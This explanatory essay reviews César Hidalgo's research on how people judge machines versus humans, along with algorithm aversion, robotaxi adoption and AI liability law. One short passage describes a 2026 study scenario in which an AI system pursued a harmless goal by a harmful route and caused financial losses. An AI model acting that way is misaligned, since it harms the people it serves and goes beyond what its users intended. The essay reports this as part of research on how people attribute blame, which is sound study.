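# César Hidalgo on what human judgments of machines imply for AI governance and liability

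## What the experiments found about judging people and machines

César Hidalgo is a physicist who directs the Center for Collective Learning at the University of Toulouse and works on economic complexity, data visualization and applied artificial intelligence. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports dozens of experiments on whether people judge an act differently when a machine performs it.

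The experiments found that people judge machines differently from humans, though not always more harshly. This matters for AI governance because voters, regulators and jurors share these reactions, which can affect how fast a society adopts automation and whom it holds responsible when a machine causes harm. Hidalgo's book describes these judgments without addressing whether they are right.

### The design

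The experiments use short scenarios that are identical except for whether a person or a machine performs the act. In one of the simplest, a driver or an autonomous excavator digs up a building site, fails to notice a grave and digs through it.

The team recruited 5,904 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each participant to stories about people or stories about machines, so that people who disliked technology were equally likely to be in either group. Each participant read seven or eight scenarios, never two versions of the same one, and about 150 to 200 people judged each scenario in each condition. Participants rated how harmful, how morally wrong or right, and how intentional the act was, and answered questions such as whether they liked the agent or would have done the same. The difference in judgment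 is the gap between the ratings of a person's act and a machine's. Perceived intention is the rating of how intentional the act seemed, which could be high for a machine whether or not machines can intend anything.

The experiments used imagined cases, and Hidalgo accepts that reactions to a story may not carry over to encounters with real machines. He argues, however, that news and social media will be among the main ways people come across machines. That seems a fair defence for findings about public opinion, though it is weaker for the reactions of someone a machine has injured. The book also makes no claim beyond the US. This caution is reasonable, because *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) reviewed 36 studies and found that cultural context is among the factors that lead people to see a machine as a moral agent.

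### Tsunamis, car accidents and biased recruiters

In the best-known scenario, a tsunami approaches a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can save half the town for certain, or try to evacuate everyone with a 50 percent chance of success. Both options have the same expected number of survivors. The team wrote three endings and showed each participant only one.

When the agent tried to save everyone and failed, participants liked the politician more than the algorithm and rated the politician's decision as morally better and less harmful. In accident-like cases such as this, the average rating fell on the "right" side of neutral for the human and on the "wrong" side for the machine. When the same gamble succeeded, participants again rated the politician much more favourably. When the agent took the safe option and saved half the town, the politician and the algorithm received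 equal ratings for harm and morality. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

Participants saw the failed gamble as about equally intentional in both conditions, so perceived intention can't explain much of that gap. Hidalgo suggests that people credit the politician with trying to do the right thing but see the algorithm as a defective system. The book also mentions algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than a person. Algorithm aversion fits the reactions to the failed gamble better than the reactions to the successful one, where participants still judged the algorithm less favorably than the politician although it had made no mistake.

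The car scenario involves no gamble. On a cold and windy day, a supermarket chain's driver or driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Participants rated the accident as more harmful when the car drove itself and rated the human driver's action as morally better. They also tended slightly to see the driverless car's action as more intentional than the driver's. Hidalgo interprets this surprising result as a sign that people attribute an accident to bad luck when a human is driving and to error when a machine is.

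The pattern reversed in scenarios about discrimination, where participants judged the human slightly more harshly than the machine and saw the human as more intentional and more responsible. In one set of scenarios, an audit reveals that a new hiring manager, or a hiring algorithm, never selects Hispanic, African American or Asian candidates, even when they are equally qualified. In another, a university's recruiter or its algorithm is biased against applicants from the same groups. The difference in judgment was clearest in the university admissions scenarios with African American or Hispanic victims. Even so, participants preferred not to replace the biased human with a machine.

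Other researchers have found a similar effect in hiring. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies and found that people were less outraged by gender discrimination when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. A company's reputation also improved less when an algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did. This leniency may not extend to the organization behind the algorithm, at least in government. *Algorithmic Discrimination in Public Service Provision* (2025) reports that citizens held public bodies just as responsible for algorithmic discrimination as for human discrimination.

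### The moral function

To look for a pattern across scenarios, Hidalgo fitted what the book calls a moral function, a formula that predicts how wrong an act seems from its perceived harm and perceived intention:

W = B1·H + B2·I + B3·H·I + η + ε

W is perceived wrongness, on a scale from 0 (extremely right) through 0.5 (neutral) to 1 (extremely wrong). H is perceived harm and I is perceived intention, each from 0 to 1. B1, B2 and B3 are weights that the regression estimates from the data. B3, the weight on the product of harm and intention, measures how much each strengthens the effect of the other. η is a constant for each participant, which accounts for individual differences such as a habit of rating everything harshly, and ε is the remaining error.

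Hidalgo estimated the function separately for acts by machines and acts by people, using more than 27,000 individual responses. Without the individual effects, the weights are:

| Agent | B1 (harm) | B2 (intention) | B3 (harm × intention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

The effect of harm on wrongness, meaning how steeply W rises with H, is B1 + B3·I. For an act that looks like an accident, with a perceived intention of 0.1, the effect is 0.345 + 0.303 × 0.1, or about 0.38, for a machine and 0.182 + 0.513 × 0.1, or about 0.23, for a human. If one such accident seems more harmful than another by half the scale, its predicted wrongness is therefore about 0.19 higher when a machine caused both and about 0.12 higher when a person did. At a perceived intention of 0.9, the effects are nearly the same, at about 0.62 for the machine and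 0.64 for the human. They are equal at a perceived intention of about 0.78.

The slopes are equal at 0.78, so an extra unit of harm counts equally against a person and a machine. One may still be rated worse overall, because total wrongness also depends on the baseline and the B2 term. When Hidalgo plotted the whole function, machines were rated worse over most of the range, and people only where harm and intention were both very high.

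The negative B2 looks strange because it seems to imply that intending an act makes it better. This is probably because the wrongness scale runs from right to wrong, and a deliberate good deed earns more credit than an accidental one, so more intention lowers W when harm is low. The full effect of intention is B2 + B3·H, and when harm is high, B3·H outweighs the negative B2. At a harm of 0.9, the effect is about 0.30 for humans and 0.10 for machines.

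Hidalgo admits that the model has a weakness. Random assignment makes the two groups of participants comparable, but harm and intention are themselves ratings, and they shift depending on whether the story names a person or a machine. Participants rated the same car accident as more harmful when no one was driving. A human act and a machine act with the same harm rating may therefore not be the same act. Hidalgo uses the ratings as inputs anyway, and calls this a "heroic" assumption, meaning one that even its users would consider untrue. The function is best taken as a compact description of the ratings, and it can't establish that intention causes people to judge as they do.

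### Intentions and outcomes

Hidalgo sums up the model by saying that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In the model, judgments of machines depend mostly on harm, while judgments of humans depend most on harm and intention together. People are therefore doing more than favouring their own kind, since a plain preference for humans would add the same penalty to every machine act without changing how much harm and intention affect the judgment.

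Taken literally, though, the principle goes too far. Harm alone explains more than 40 percent of the variation in wrongness for both humans and machines, and intention alone explains at most 2 percent, so people judge humans by outcomes too. Intention also affects judgments of machines, since their interaction term of 0.303 is well above zero. The book acknowledges this and calls the principle a simplification. Hidalgo has been less careful elsewhere, making claims that the coefficients do not support. The Scientific American essay *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes an approach to judging machines in which intent is "irrelevant", and in the unSILOed Podcast episode *Knowledge vs. Know-How*, Hidalgo said that we don't care whether the machine was trying to do the right thing.

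The discrimination scenarios also fit the slogan poorly. Participants attributed much more intention to biased humans than to biased algorithms, yet condemned them only a little more. Hidalgo compares this with the US Supreme Court's 1971 *Griggs* ruling and infers that people judge unfair cases by the outcome, whether the agent is a human or a machine.

The book's second principle is that people tend to see human acts as either highly intentional or hardly intentional at all, while their ratings of machines' intention fall in between. In City Journal's *Man Judging Machine*, Hidalgo said that we either think a person did something on purpose or excuse them completely. People fully excuse a driver who swerves to avoid a falling tree, but not a driverless car that does the same, because they never rate the car's intention quite so low. They also readily see a human recruiter's bias as deliberate,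 and an algorithm's as less so. According to the book, this difference in perceived intention accounts for most of the harsher judgment of humans in cases of unfairness, but not for the harsher judgment of machines in cases of physical harm.

In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) found independent evidence for the all-or-nothing pattern when they asked participants to explain their ratings in their own words. Participants described humans either as fully responsible or as not culpable because the act was a mistake, and often described AIs as programmed and therefore unintentional. Seeing the human and machine versions side by side did not significantly change people's judgments.

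One piece of evidence for the outcome principle is weaker than the book's summary suggests. Hidalgo says the principle helps explain a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which participants blamed a human repairman for diverting a runaway train to kill one miner and save four, but blamed a robot for *not* diverting it. Hidalgo's team repeated the experiment with 711 participants. In the original scenario, participants blamed the human more than the robot (45 against 37 on a scale of 100), and blamed acting more than doing nothing, but the team found no sign that people held the two agents to opposite standards. A contrast appeared only when the team made the lone miner the repairman's father or the robot's builder. Blame for the human then rose to 52 for acting and fell to 30 for doing nothing, while blame for the robot hardly changed.

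### Replications and later experiments

The closest thing to a replication comes from Hidalgo's own group. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo gave nine scenarios, eight of them from the book, to people in the United Kingdom and kept 625 valid responses. Most of the results reappeared, with smaller effects. The estimated effect of harm was 0.334 + 0.158·I for machines and 0.204 + 0.226·I for humans, where I is perceived intention. When I is 0.1, these effects are about 0.35 and 0.23, very near the book's figures. But the two lines never cross within the scale, so harm weighs more heavily against machines even when the act seems fully intended. The extra weight on harm in machine accidents therefore looks fairly solid, but the book's crossing point near 0.78 looks less certain. Intention also had its own effect on judgments of machines,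 with roughly 60 percent of the weight it had for humans when harm was at its median.

Research outside the group is harder to reconcile. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people were less willing to blame artificial agents when the outcome was bad than when it was neutral, the reverse of what we would expect if people judged machines by outcomes. A 2024 study in the US, Japan and Germany, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, describes the evidence on blaming machines and humans as mixed and strongly dependent on context. On driving, for example, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which participants blamed the automated system less when it shared the driving with a human and both erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

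Whether anyone did anything wrong may explain some of this conflict. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and that this held equally for humans and machines. In Hidalgo's car scenarios, a tree falls or a pedestrian runs out, and no driver makes a mistake. With no violation to judge, people may respond to whether the driver was a human or a machine. It also matters that many of these studies measured blame, whereas the moral function predicts wrongness.

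None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 repeats the book's scenarios, and the book's participants answered before the current generation of AI systems existed. The scenarios also concern what the book calls weak AI, systems built for a narrow set of tasks. "Machine" may also be too broad a category, since participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) saw considerably more moral agency in some of the 14 AI systems they rated than in others.

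That variation could change the results. When Zhang and colleagues described the machine as able to plan and act, participants judged it more as they would a human, and the distance between the two moral functions fell by more than half, from 0.0675 to 0.0298. Describing it as able to feel had no reliable effect. People now seem ready to see foresight in software. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), fifty participants read about an AI system that received a harmless goal and chose a harmful way to reach it, causing financial losses. They rated the outcome as far more foreseeable to the AI than to its user (67.9 against 38.1). The experiment had no human agent doing the same thing, so it doesn't test Hidalgo's comparison. Together with the British result, though, it gives some reason to expect a smaller difference between judgments of humans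 and AI agents than Hidalgo reported in 2021 for excavators and algorithms.

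## How public reactions could slow or distort the adoption of automation

Hidalgo draws several conclusions about the adoption of automation from these judgments. The experiments did not measure adoption, since participants never had to buy, use or vote on anything. Each conclusion therefore relies on an assumption about how people act on their judgments, or how firms and governments respond to them.

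### Rejecting a better machine

The book's main example is a medical diagnosis tool that makes fewer mistakes than doctors. Hidalgo and colleagues warn that people may reject such a tool if they judge its failures more harshly than a doctor's, or if those failures attract worse publicity. Patients would then suffer errors that the tool could have prevented.

As a hypothetical example, suppose doctors make 100 errors a year and an automated tool would make 60 on the same patients. If people give each machine error double weight, the tool's 60 errors count as 120, so it looks worse than the doctors even though it would make 40 fewer errors. It would have to make fewer than 50 errors to look better.

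In this example, the tool looks worse only if one machine error counts for more than 100/60, or about 1.67, human errors. The book doesn't estimate this weight, but its moral function gives a rough hint. For acts that look like accidents, wrongness rose about 1.6 times as steeply with harm for machines as for humans. At that weight, the tool's 60 errors would count as 96, so it would still look slightly better than people. The comparison is loose because participants rated single acts, not a year's record of errors. Still, it suggests that harsher judgment threatens machines that are slightly better than people more than machines that are far better.

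Publicity could matter more. If the news reported all 60 machine errors but only ten of the doctors' 100 (again, invented numbers), the public would get the wrong impression even if it judged every error equally. The experiments presented one story at a time, so they provide no evidence about the effect of uneven coverage.

Hidalgo also worries about the opposite bias. People who favour machines may adopt harmful technology and not notice the harm until it is substantial. This might happen with biased algorithms, since people react to them slightly more mildly than to biased humans. One algorithm can screen applicants for many employers, so even a small difference in judgment could let a bias spread widely. Hidalgo asks whether algorithm aversion is something to embrace or a pitfall to avoid, and leaves the question open.

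### Transparency and visible errors

In a World Economic Forum essay, *Trusting machines versus humans*, Hidalgo accepts that machines need to be transparent, but warns that people who see a machine's individual errors may turn against it even when it would be an improvement.

The argument relies on five experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported in *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants forecast either how well business school applicants would do or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own but in one experiment another person's. In four of the five experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's past results, the human's, both or neither before they chose.

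The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 percent more for the airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This held even for participants who saw both sets of results, 83 percent of whom had seen the model beat the human. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

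Participants also expected far too much of the model. In the largest study, those who had seen no results thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. They overestimated people too, expecting about 17 correct ranks when people got about 2, so disappointment alone can't explain why only the model lost support. Among participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55 percent still bet on it after seeing it perform, compared with 63 percent of those who hadn't seen it perform.

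The researchers showed some participants the model's individual forecasts. They gave the comparison groups a description of the model, but no forecasts or accuracy score. Hidalgo's essay wrongly suggests that the comparison groups knew the forecasts' overall accuracy. The experiments show that people trust an imperfect model less after watching it work. They don't show whether people would keep trusting it if they saw only its overall accuracy, which someone designing a transparency rule would want to know.

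Oversight also depends on people seeing a system's errors, because hiding them protects bad systems as well as good ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant that was always right 67 percent of the time and one that was always wrong 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 percent of the time, so they couldn't tell which kind of assistant they had.

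*Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes the proper aim as calibrated trust, which matches a system's reliability, rather than simply high trust. People need to see a system's errors to calibrate their trust, but the forecasting experiments suggest that this is not enough, since people could watch a model win and still bet against it. Giving users some control may help, and it doesn't require anyone to conceal errors. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), the same three researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

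Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms more willingly when they don't see the errors, or don't see the algorithm at all, as often happens to patients in doctors' offices. A firm that fears a hostile reaction may therefore hide its AI rather than stop using it. Algorithm aversion would then distort adoption without slowing it, and make the systems harder to oversee.

### Delegation and blame

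Managers may also avoid AI because the public may hold their company more responsible when AI causes offence. In three of the book's scenarios, a company commissions an advertisement from a marketer or an AI marketing system, and the result shocks and outrages some of the public. In one, a fashion company wants to illustrate addiction to clothes. Hidalgo and colleagues found that participants disliked the marketer and the AI about equally and saw neither as more immoral. But when AI had made the advertisement, participants held the company more responsible and were more inclined to say that it should respond to the public. They also assigned more responsibility to those higher up when AI was involved in scenarios about plagiarised song lyrics, a blasphemous comedy sketch and a lewd performance.

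Hidalgo infers that managers who use AI lose a "firewall" against blame. When they delegate to an employee, they can blame that person if the work goes badly and still take credit if it goes well. With AI they have no employee to blame, which gives cautious management teams a reason not to adopt it.

The shift in responsibility is plausible, though part of it may come from the question, since a marketing system can't apologise to the public. The effect on managers is a guess, because the experiment recorded how observers assign responsibility, and a real manager would weigh the risk of blame against the money AI saves. Participants also chose only between the company and whoever made the advertisement, so the results don't show whether a company could blame the AI's supplier. In discrimination cases, using an algorithm may even protect a company from some public anger, since Bigman and colleagues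 found that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

Even if Hidalgo is right about managers, the result need not be bad. A company that expects to be blamed for an AI system's advertisement has more reason to check it before publication, and some of the adoption that the expectation of blame prevents would have been careless.

### Credit for successes

Hidalgo told City Journal that people tend to take machine improvements for granted. If he is right, a machine loses support when it fails but gains little when it succeeds, so its reputation may suffer even if its record is good.

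The book's evidence for this is uneven. The successful tsunami evacuation supports it, because participants rated the politician well above the algorithm. In other scenarios, a new manager, recruiter or algorithm corrected earlier discrimination in hiring, university admissions or pay. Participants were somewhat more willing to promote the human, but rated the human and the algorithm similarly on most other questions. The difference was large only in the policing scenario, where a new squad of officers or robots treated innocent members of a minority more fairly than before. Participants rated the human officers much better than the robots.

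People also seem willing to trust and keep using a machine that gets things right, though they may not give it moral credit. Jones and colleagues found that a record of good advice increased people's reliance on AI advisers more than their reliance on human ones.

### Job losses

Hidalgo's own data also contain evidence against a general public resistance to automation. Hidalgo and colleagues described employers that cut costs and dismissed local staff. In four scenarios, a trucking company, a resort chain, a nuclear power plant and a school replaced workers with either machines or temporary foreign workers. Six more scenarios, set in workplaces such as a law firm, a hospital and a film studio, compared five ways to cut costs:

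- buying an AI system or other technology
- opening a branch in a low-income country (offshoring)
- hiring a foreign contractor (outsourcing)
- bringing in foreign workers on temporary visas
- replacing older workers with younger ones

Participants generally approved more of the technology than of the human alternatives, and were less willing to ban it. Among the human alternatives, they objected least to offshoring, followed by outsourcing, and most to temporary foreign workers and to replacing older staff with younger people. The preference for technology was much stronger for truck drivers than for nuclear technicians. It disappeared for teachers, because participants strongly opposed replacing them with either technology or other people.

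Hidalgo suggests several explanations. People may think it futile to compete with a machine, or see technology as progress. They may be biased against foreigners, or consider it more exploitative to profit from low wages than from technology. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The results suggest that a government under pressure to protect jobs may find it easier to restrict foreign labour than automation, and that a company may choose to automate partly because the public will object less. But participants still reacted negatively to job losses from technology, though less than to the alternatives, and local workers lost their jobs in every version. The results also don't contradict the harsher judgment of machines in accidents, because an employer makes the decision in all the job scenarios, so participants were comparing human decisions rather than judging a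 machine's act.

### Algorithm aversion in recent research

Participants' answers to the book's questions about surveillance also depended on the setting. They preferred human observers to facial recognition in a school, but slightly preferred cameras to security officers at an airport. Recent research on algorithm aversion supports this emphasis on context. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, people responded less favourably to AI, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.21). The researchers argue that this resistance varies strongly with context, is changing fast and often reflects how it is studied.

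MIT Sloan describes a separate meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. If either condition is missing, they prefer a human. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions.

Patients' wish for personal attention complicates Hidalgo's medical example. In announcing the findings, MIT Sloan (2025) asked whether people would trust an AI doctor to diagnose skin cancer even if it were more accurate than a human one. A patient who wants personal attention might refuse before the AI has made any mistake, and a fairer public attitude to machine errors would not change that patient's mind.

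In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 percent of cases, and participants from the military academy at West Point did so in 44.4 percent. The researchers count this as algorithm aversion, but the figures don't show whether people would have accepted the same advice from a human.

In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. Across the experiments, reliance on the AI began high and fell only when participants saw evidence that it was wrong. Similarly, participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments had more confidence in the model than in the human if they had not seen the model perform. Both sets of results support Hidalgo's claim that visible errors reduce trust. But they also suggest that his opposite worry, that people may trust machines too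 much, deserves at least as much attention where people rarely find out whether the advice was right.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis test the predictions outside the laboratory, in a setting where machines can cause physical harm. The book cites a survey in which three-quarters of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that, of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed between February and May 2026, only 5 percent had recently used a driverless taxi and most doubted that the cars were safe. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, October 2026) reports that Americans may be warming to the technology, though many are not ready to let a car drive for them.

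Use of driverless taxis has grown anyway. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put its total at 14 cities. In California, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, a state record, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

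Opinion and use can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during the year while more of them said they would consider using it. A taxi service can grow by serving a willing minority, so the wary majority affects it mainly by pressing governments to restrict it.

Driverless taxis are operating despite public wariness, though it may have slowed their adoption. The number of rides depends on how many cars Waymo runs and where regulators allow them, as well as on demand. The surveys also don't show whether people are wary because they judge a machine's accidents more harshly than a driver's or because they doubt that the cars are safe.

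## Who should answer for harm done by a machine

When a machine injures someone, a court has to decide which person or company should pay, whatever the public thinks of the machine. Hidalgo and colleagues take up this problem in the book's last chapter, "Liable Machines", but spend only about three pages on liability law. They begin by doubting whether anyone can reduce morality to rules for a machine to follow.

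### Gödel, Asimov and the limits of rules

The chapter retells a story from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* about Herbie, a mind-reading robot. Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Herbie knows that the truth would hurt people's feelings, so it tells them what they want to hear, and the lies soon come out. When a scientist points out that both answering and staying silent will hurt someone, Herbie collapses. The chapter's other example is Kara, an android maid in the 2018 video game *Detroit: Become Human*, who is supposed to obey her owner and protect his daughter. She can't do both once he becomes violent towards the girl.

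Hidalgo connects these stories to the incompleteness theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorems concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a computer to check. In its modern form, the first theorem covers any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Every such system has a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that statement as an axiom produces a larger system with another unprovable statement. The second theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency.

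Hidalgo argues that since mathematics is incomplete, we have no reason to believe a system as complex as morality is complete. If morality is incomplete, he says, trying to reduce machine morality to a set of rules is naive.

The theorems don't support this conclusion. They apply to systems that include enough arithmetic, regardless of their complexity. Alfred Tarski proved that elementary geometry, which lacks the arithmetic Gödel's proof needs, is complete. No one has shown that morality is a formal system, let alone one that includes arithmetic. Herbie's problem is also different, because its law gives contradictory instructions, whereas Gödel's theorem is about consistent systems in which some statements have no proof. Even if a moral code left some questions undecided, it could still settle many others, just as mathematicians prove results from incomplete axioms.

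Hidalgo hedges the argument from Gödel with "may" and "probably", and it works better as a metaphor. The stories make a stronger case without Gödel, because they show that rules that work for one person can conflict when several people are involved. Lawmakers handle such conflicts with exceptions and with open standards such as "reasonable care", which courts apply to the facts of each case. Much of liability law consists of such standards.

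### Negligence, recklessness, strict liability and vicarious liability

Hidalgo takes most of his legal framework from a 2011 book chapter by the philosopher Peter Asaro. An invented example, in which a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, shows how the main doctrines differ:

- **Negligence:** The manufacturer never tested the brakes on wet pavement. It failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Hidalgo includes failing to warn people of such a risk, and says that courts usually compare a manufacturer's care with industry standards or common sense.
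- **Recklessness:** The manufacturer knew that the brakes failed in the rain, or avoided finding out, and sold the robot anyway.
- **Strict liability:** The robot left the factory with a cracked brake part. The manufacturer has to pay even if it inspected its robots carefully.
- **Vicarious liability:** An employee of the delivery company was steering the robot remotely and wasn't paying attention. The company has to pay for its employee's carelessness.

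Product liability is the law on harm caused by defective products. Hidalgo describes it in terms of negligence and recklessness and leaves out strict liability. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) lists three kinds of defect that US courts recognise: manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. Manufacturing defects, such as a flaw that makes a soda bottle explode, lead to strict liability. For design defects, some courts consider what consumers would expect, while others weigh risks against benefits and look for a reasonable alternative design.

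The omission matters because Hidalgo worries mainly that the risks of versatile, learning machines are hard to foresee. A negligence claim fails if the defendant could not have foreseen the risk, but a claim over a manufacturing defect doesn't depend on foresight. Strict liability may help less with software than with soda bottles, though, because a flaw in a trained model is usually present in every copy, so a US court would probably treat it as a design defect. The injured person might then have to show that a reasonable safer design existed, which is close to showing that the manufacturer was careless.

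Hidalgo uses "vicarious liability" more broadly than lawyers do. His examples include a dog's owner and the manufacturer of a car, and he mentions a proposal to treat robots like domesticated animals, which have some autonomy but no moral responsibility. Lawyers would usually say the owner or manufacturer is liable in their own right. Vicarious liability normally requires that someone else, such as an employee, committed a legal wrong, and a machine can't commit one. A court would therefore have to extend the doctrine to hold a company vicariously liable for a robot that acted on its own.

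### Dividing the responsibility

Selbst finds a similar problem with foresight when people use AI to help make decisions. A doctor may rely on a diagnostic tool because it detects patterns that people can't see, but for the same reason the doctor may be unable to tell when it is wrong. If greater care would not have revealed the error, the doctor wasn't negligent. AI could therefore reduce injuries and still leave the people it does injure unable to win a negligence claim.

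That may be too pessimistic, since a risk can be foreseeable even when no one can predict each error. A hospital that knows its tool misses 3 tumours in 100 can foresee missed tumours. A court could then decide whether the hospital should have had doctors check more scans.

Hidalgo also doubts that anyone can easily divide liability among data, algorithms, hardware and programmers when several of them contribute to one accident. Suppose the delivery robot hits a wheelchair user at dusk. Its training images included few wheelchairs, its camera worked poorly in low light, and the delivery company had raised its top speed. If fixing any one of these problems would have prevented the accident, there is no obvious way to assign each a percentage of the blame. Courts already divide fault among several defendants, but it may be harder to find out what each one contributed when the accident involves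 a learning system.

The law generally protects manufacturers when someone uses a product in a wholly unintended way. Hidalgo's example is using an umbrella as a parachute. The intended uses of an AI system are harder to define, so he expects that manufacturers may restrict reprogramming to limit their liability. These restrictions might prevent some accidents, but they would also stop users from repairing or improving what they own.

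Hidalgo concludes that responsibility for a machine's actions always falls on humans and that the open question is "which humans?" He doesn't argue for the first claim, but one practical reason to accept it is that a machine has no money to pay damages. His finding that responsibility moves up the chain of command helps little in deciding which humans are responsible, because it doesn't distinguish a machine's manufacturer from its user. Selbst warns against moving all liability to manufacturers, because users could then escape their duty of care by "buying a fancier computer".

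The chapter leaves these questions unanswered:

- How much responsibility should manufacturers bear, and how much should users bear?
- How should responsibility be divided among hardware, software and data?
- Who should answer for mistakes that come from users' own data, public sources or crowdsourced work?
- How far should people be able to tinker with AI systems and reprogram them?
- Should AI software be open-source, private or something in between?

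### The European Union's answers

The European Union has since answered several of these questions for defective products in a revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Several of its rules deal with the difficulties that Hidalgo raised:

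- **Learning:** In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to learn after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that a later software update introduces.
- **Several contributors:** If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies can then divide the cost among themselves.
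- **Reprogramming:** Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.
- **Open-source software:** The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.
- **Complexity:** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the injured person shows that it is likely.

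Foresight still matters in one respect, because a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may limit this defence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it later that year. National law therefore still governs most negligence claims over AI in the EU. In the United States, product liability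 is mostly a matter of state law.

### What *Griggs* decided

Discrimination is the only area where Hidalgo makes a definite claim about existing law. He reads the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power* as holding that discriminatory outcomes, whatever the employer intended, violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination. He told *City Journal* that public judgments of bias are consistent with this rule.

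Hidalgo is right that *Griggs* did not require intent, but it did require more than an unequal outcome. Duke Power required new applicants at a North Carolina plant to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests to work in any department except the lowest-paid one. The Court ruled against the company because these requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the jobs. If the tests had predicted job performance well, the company could have defended them as a business necessity.

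Congress wrote this kind of claim, known as disparate impact, into the statute in 1991. According to SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, an employer may be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately affects a protected group if business necessity cannot justify the policy, or if the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

Intent still matters in US law. Title VII also forbids disparate treatment, or intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Under the 1991 act, victims of intentional discrimination can win compensatory and punitive damages that are not available for disparate impact alone.

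The experiments are also a poor test of whether the public agrees with *Griggs*. The blanket rejection of minority candidates in the hiring scenario looks more like disparate treatment than a neutral test with unequal effects, and the scenario gives participants no business reason to weigh.

In slides for a conference talk, Hidalgo concluded from the small differences between humans and machines that intent is "not a strong predictor of judgment in fairness scenarios". But the book's summary attributes the slightly harsher judgment of biased humans mostly to perceived intention. Both can be true if intention has a small effect, but then people aren't judging by outcomes alone. The effect could also be larger than it looks if people judge machines more harshly for some other reason, which would partly cancel it out. A better experiment would compare judgments of a recruiter who discriminates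 deliberately with judgments of one who uses an unfair test in good faith.

### US federal policy in 2026

The federal government now wants intent to play a larger part. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a passage under which disparate impact would remain mainly as a way to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination.

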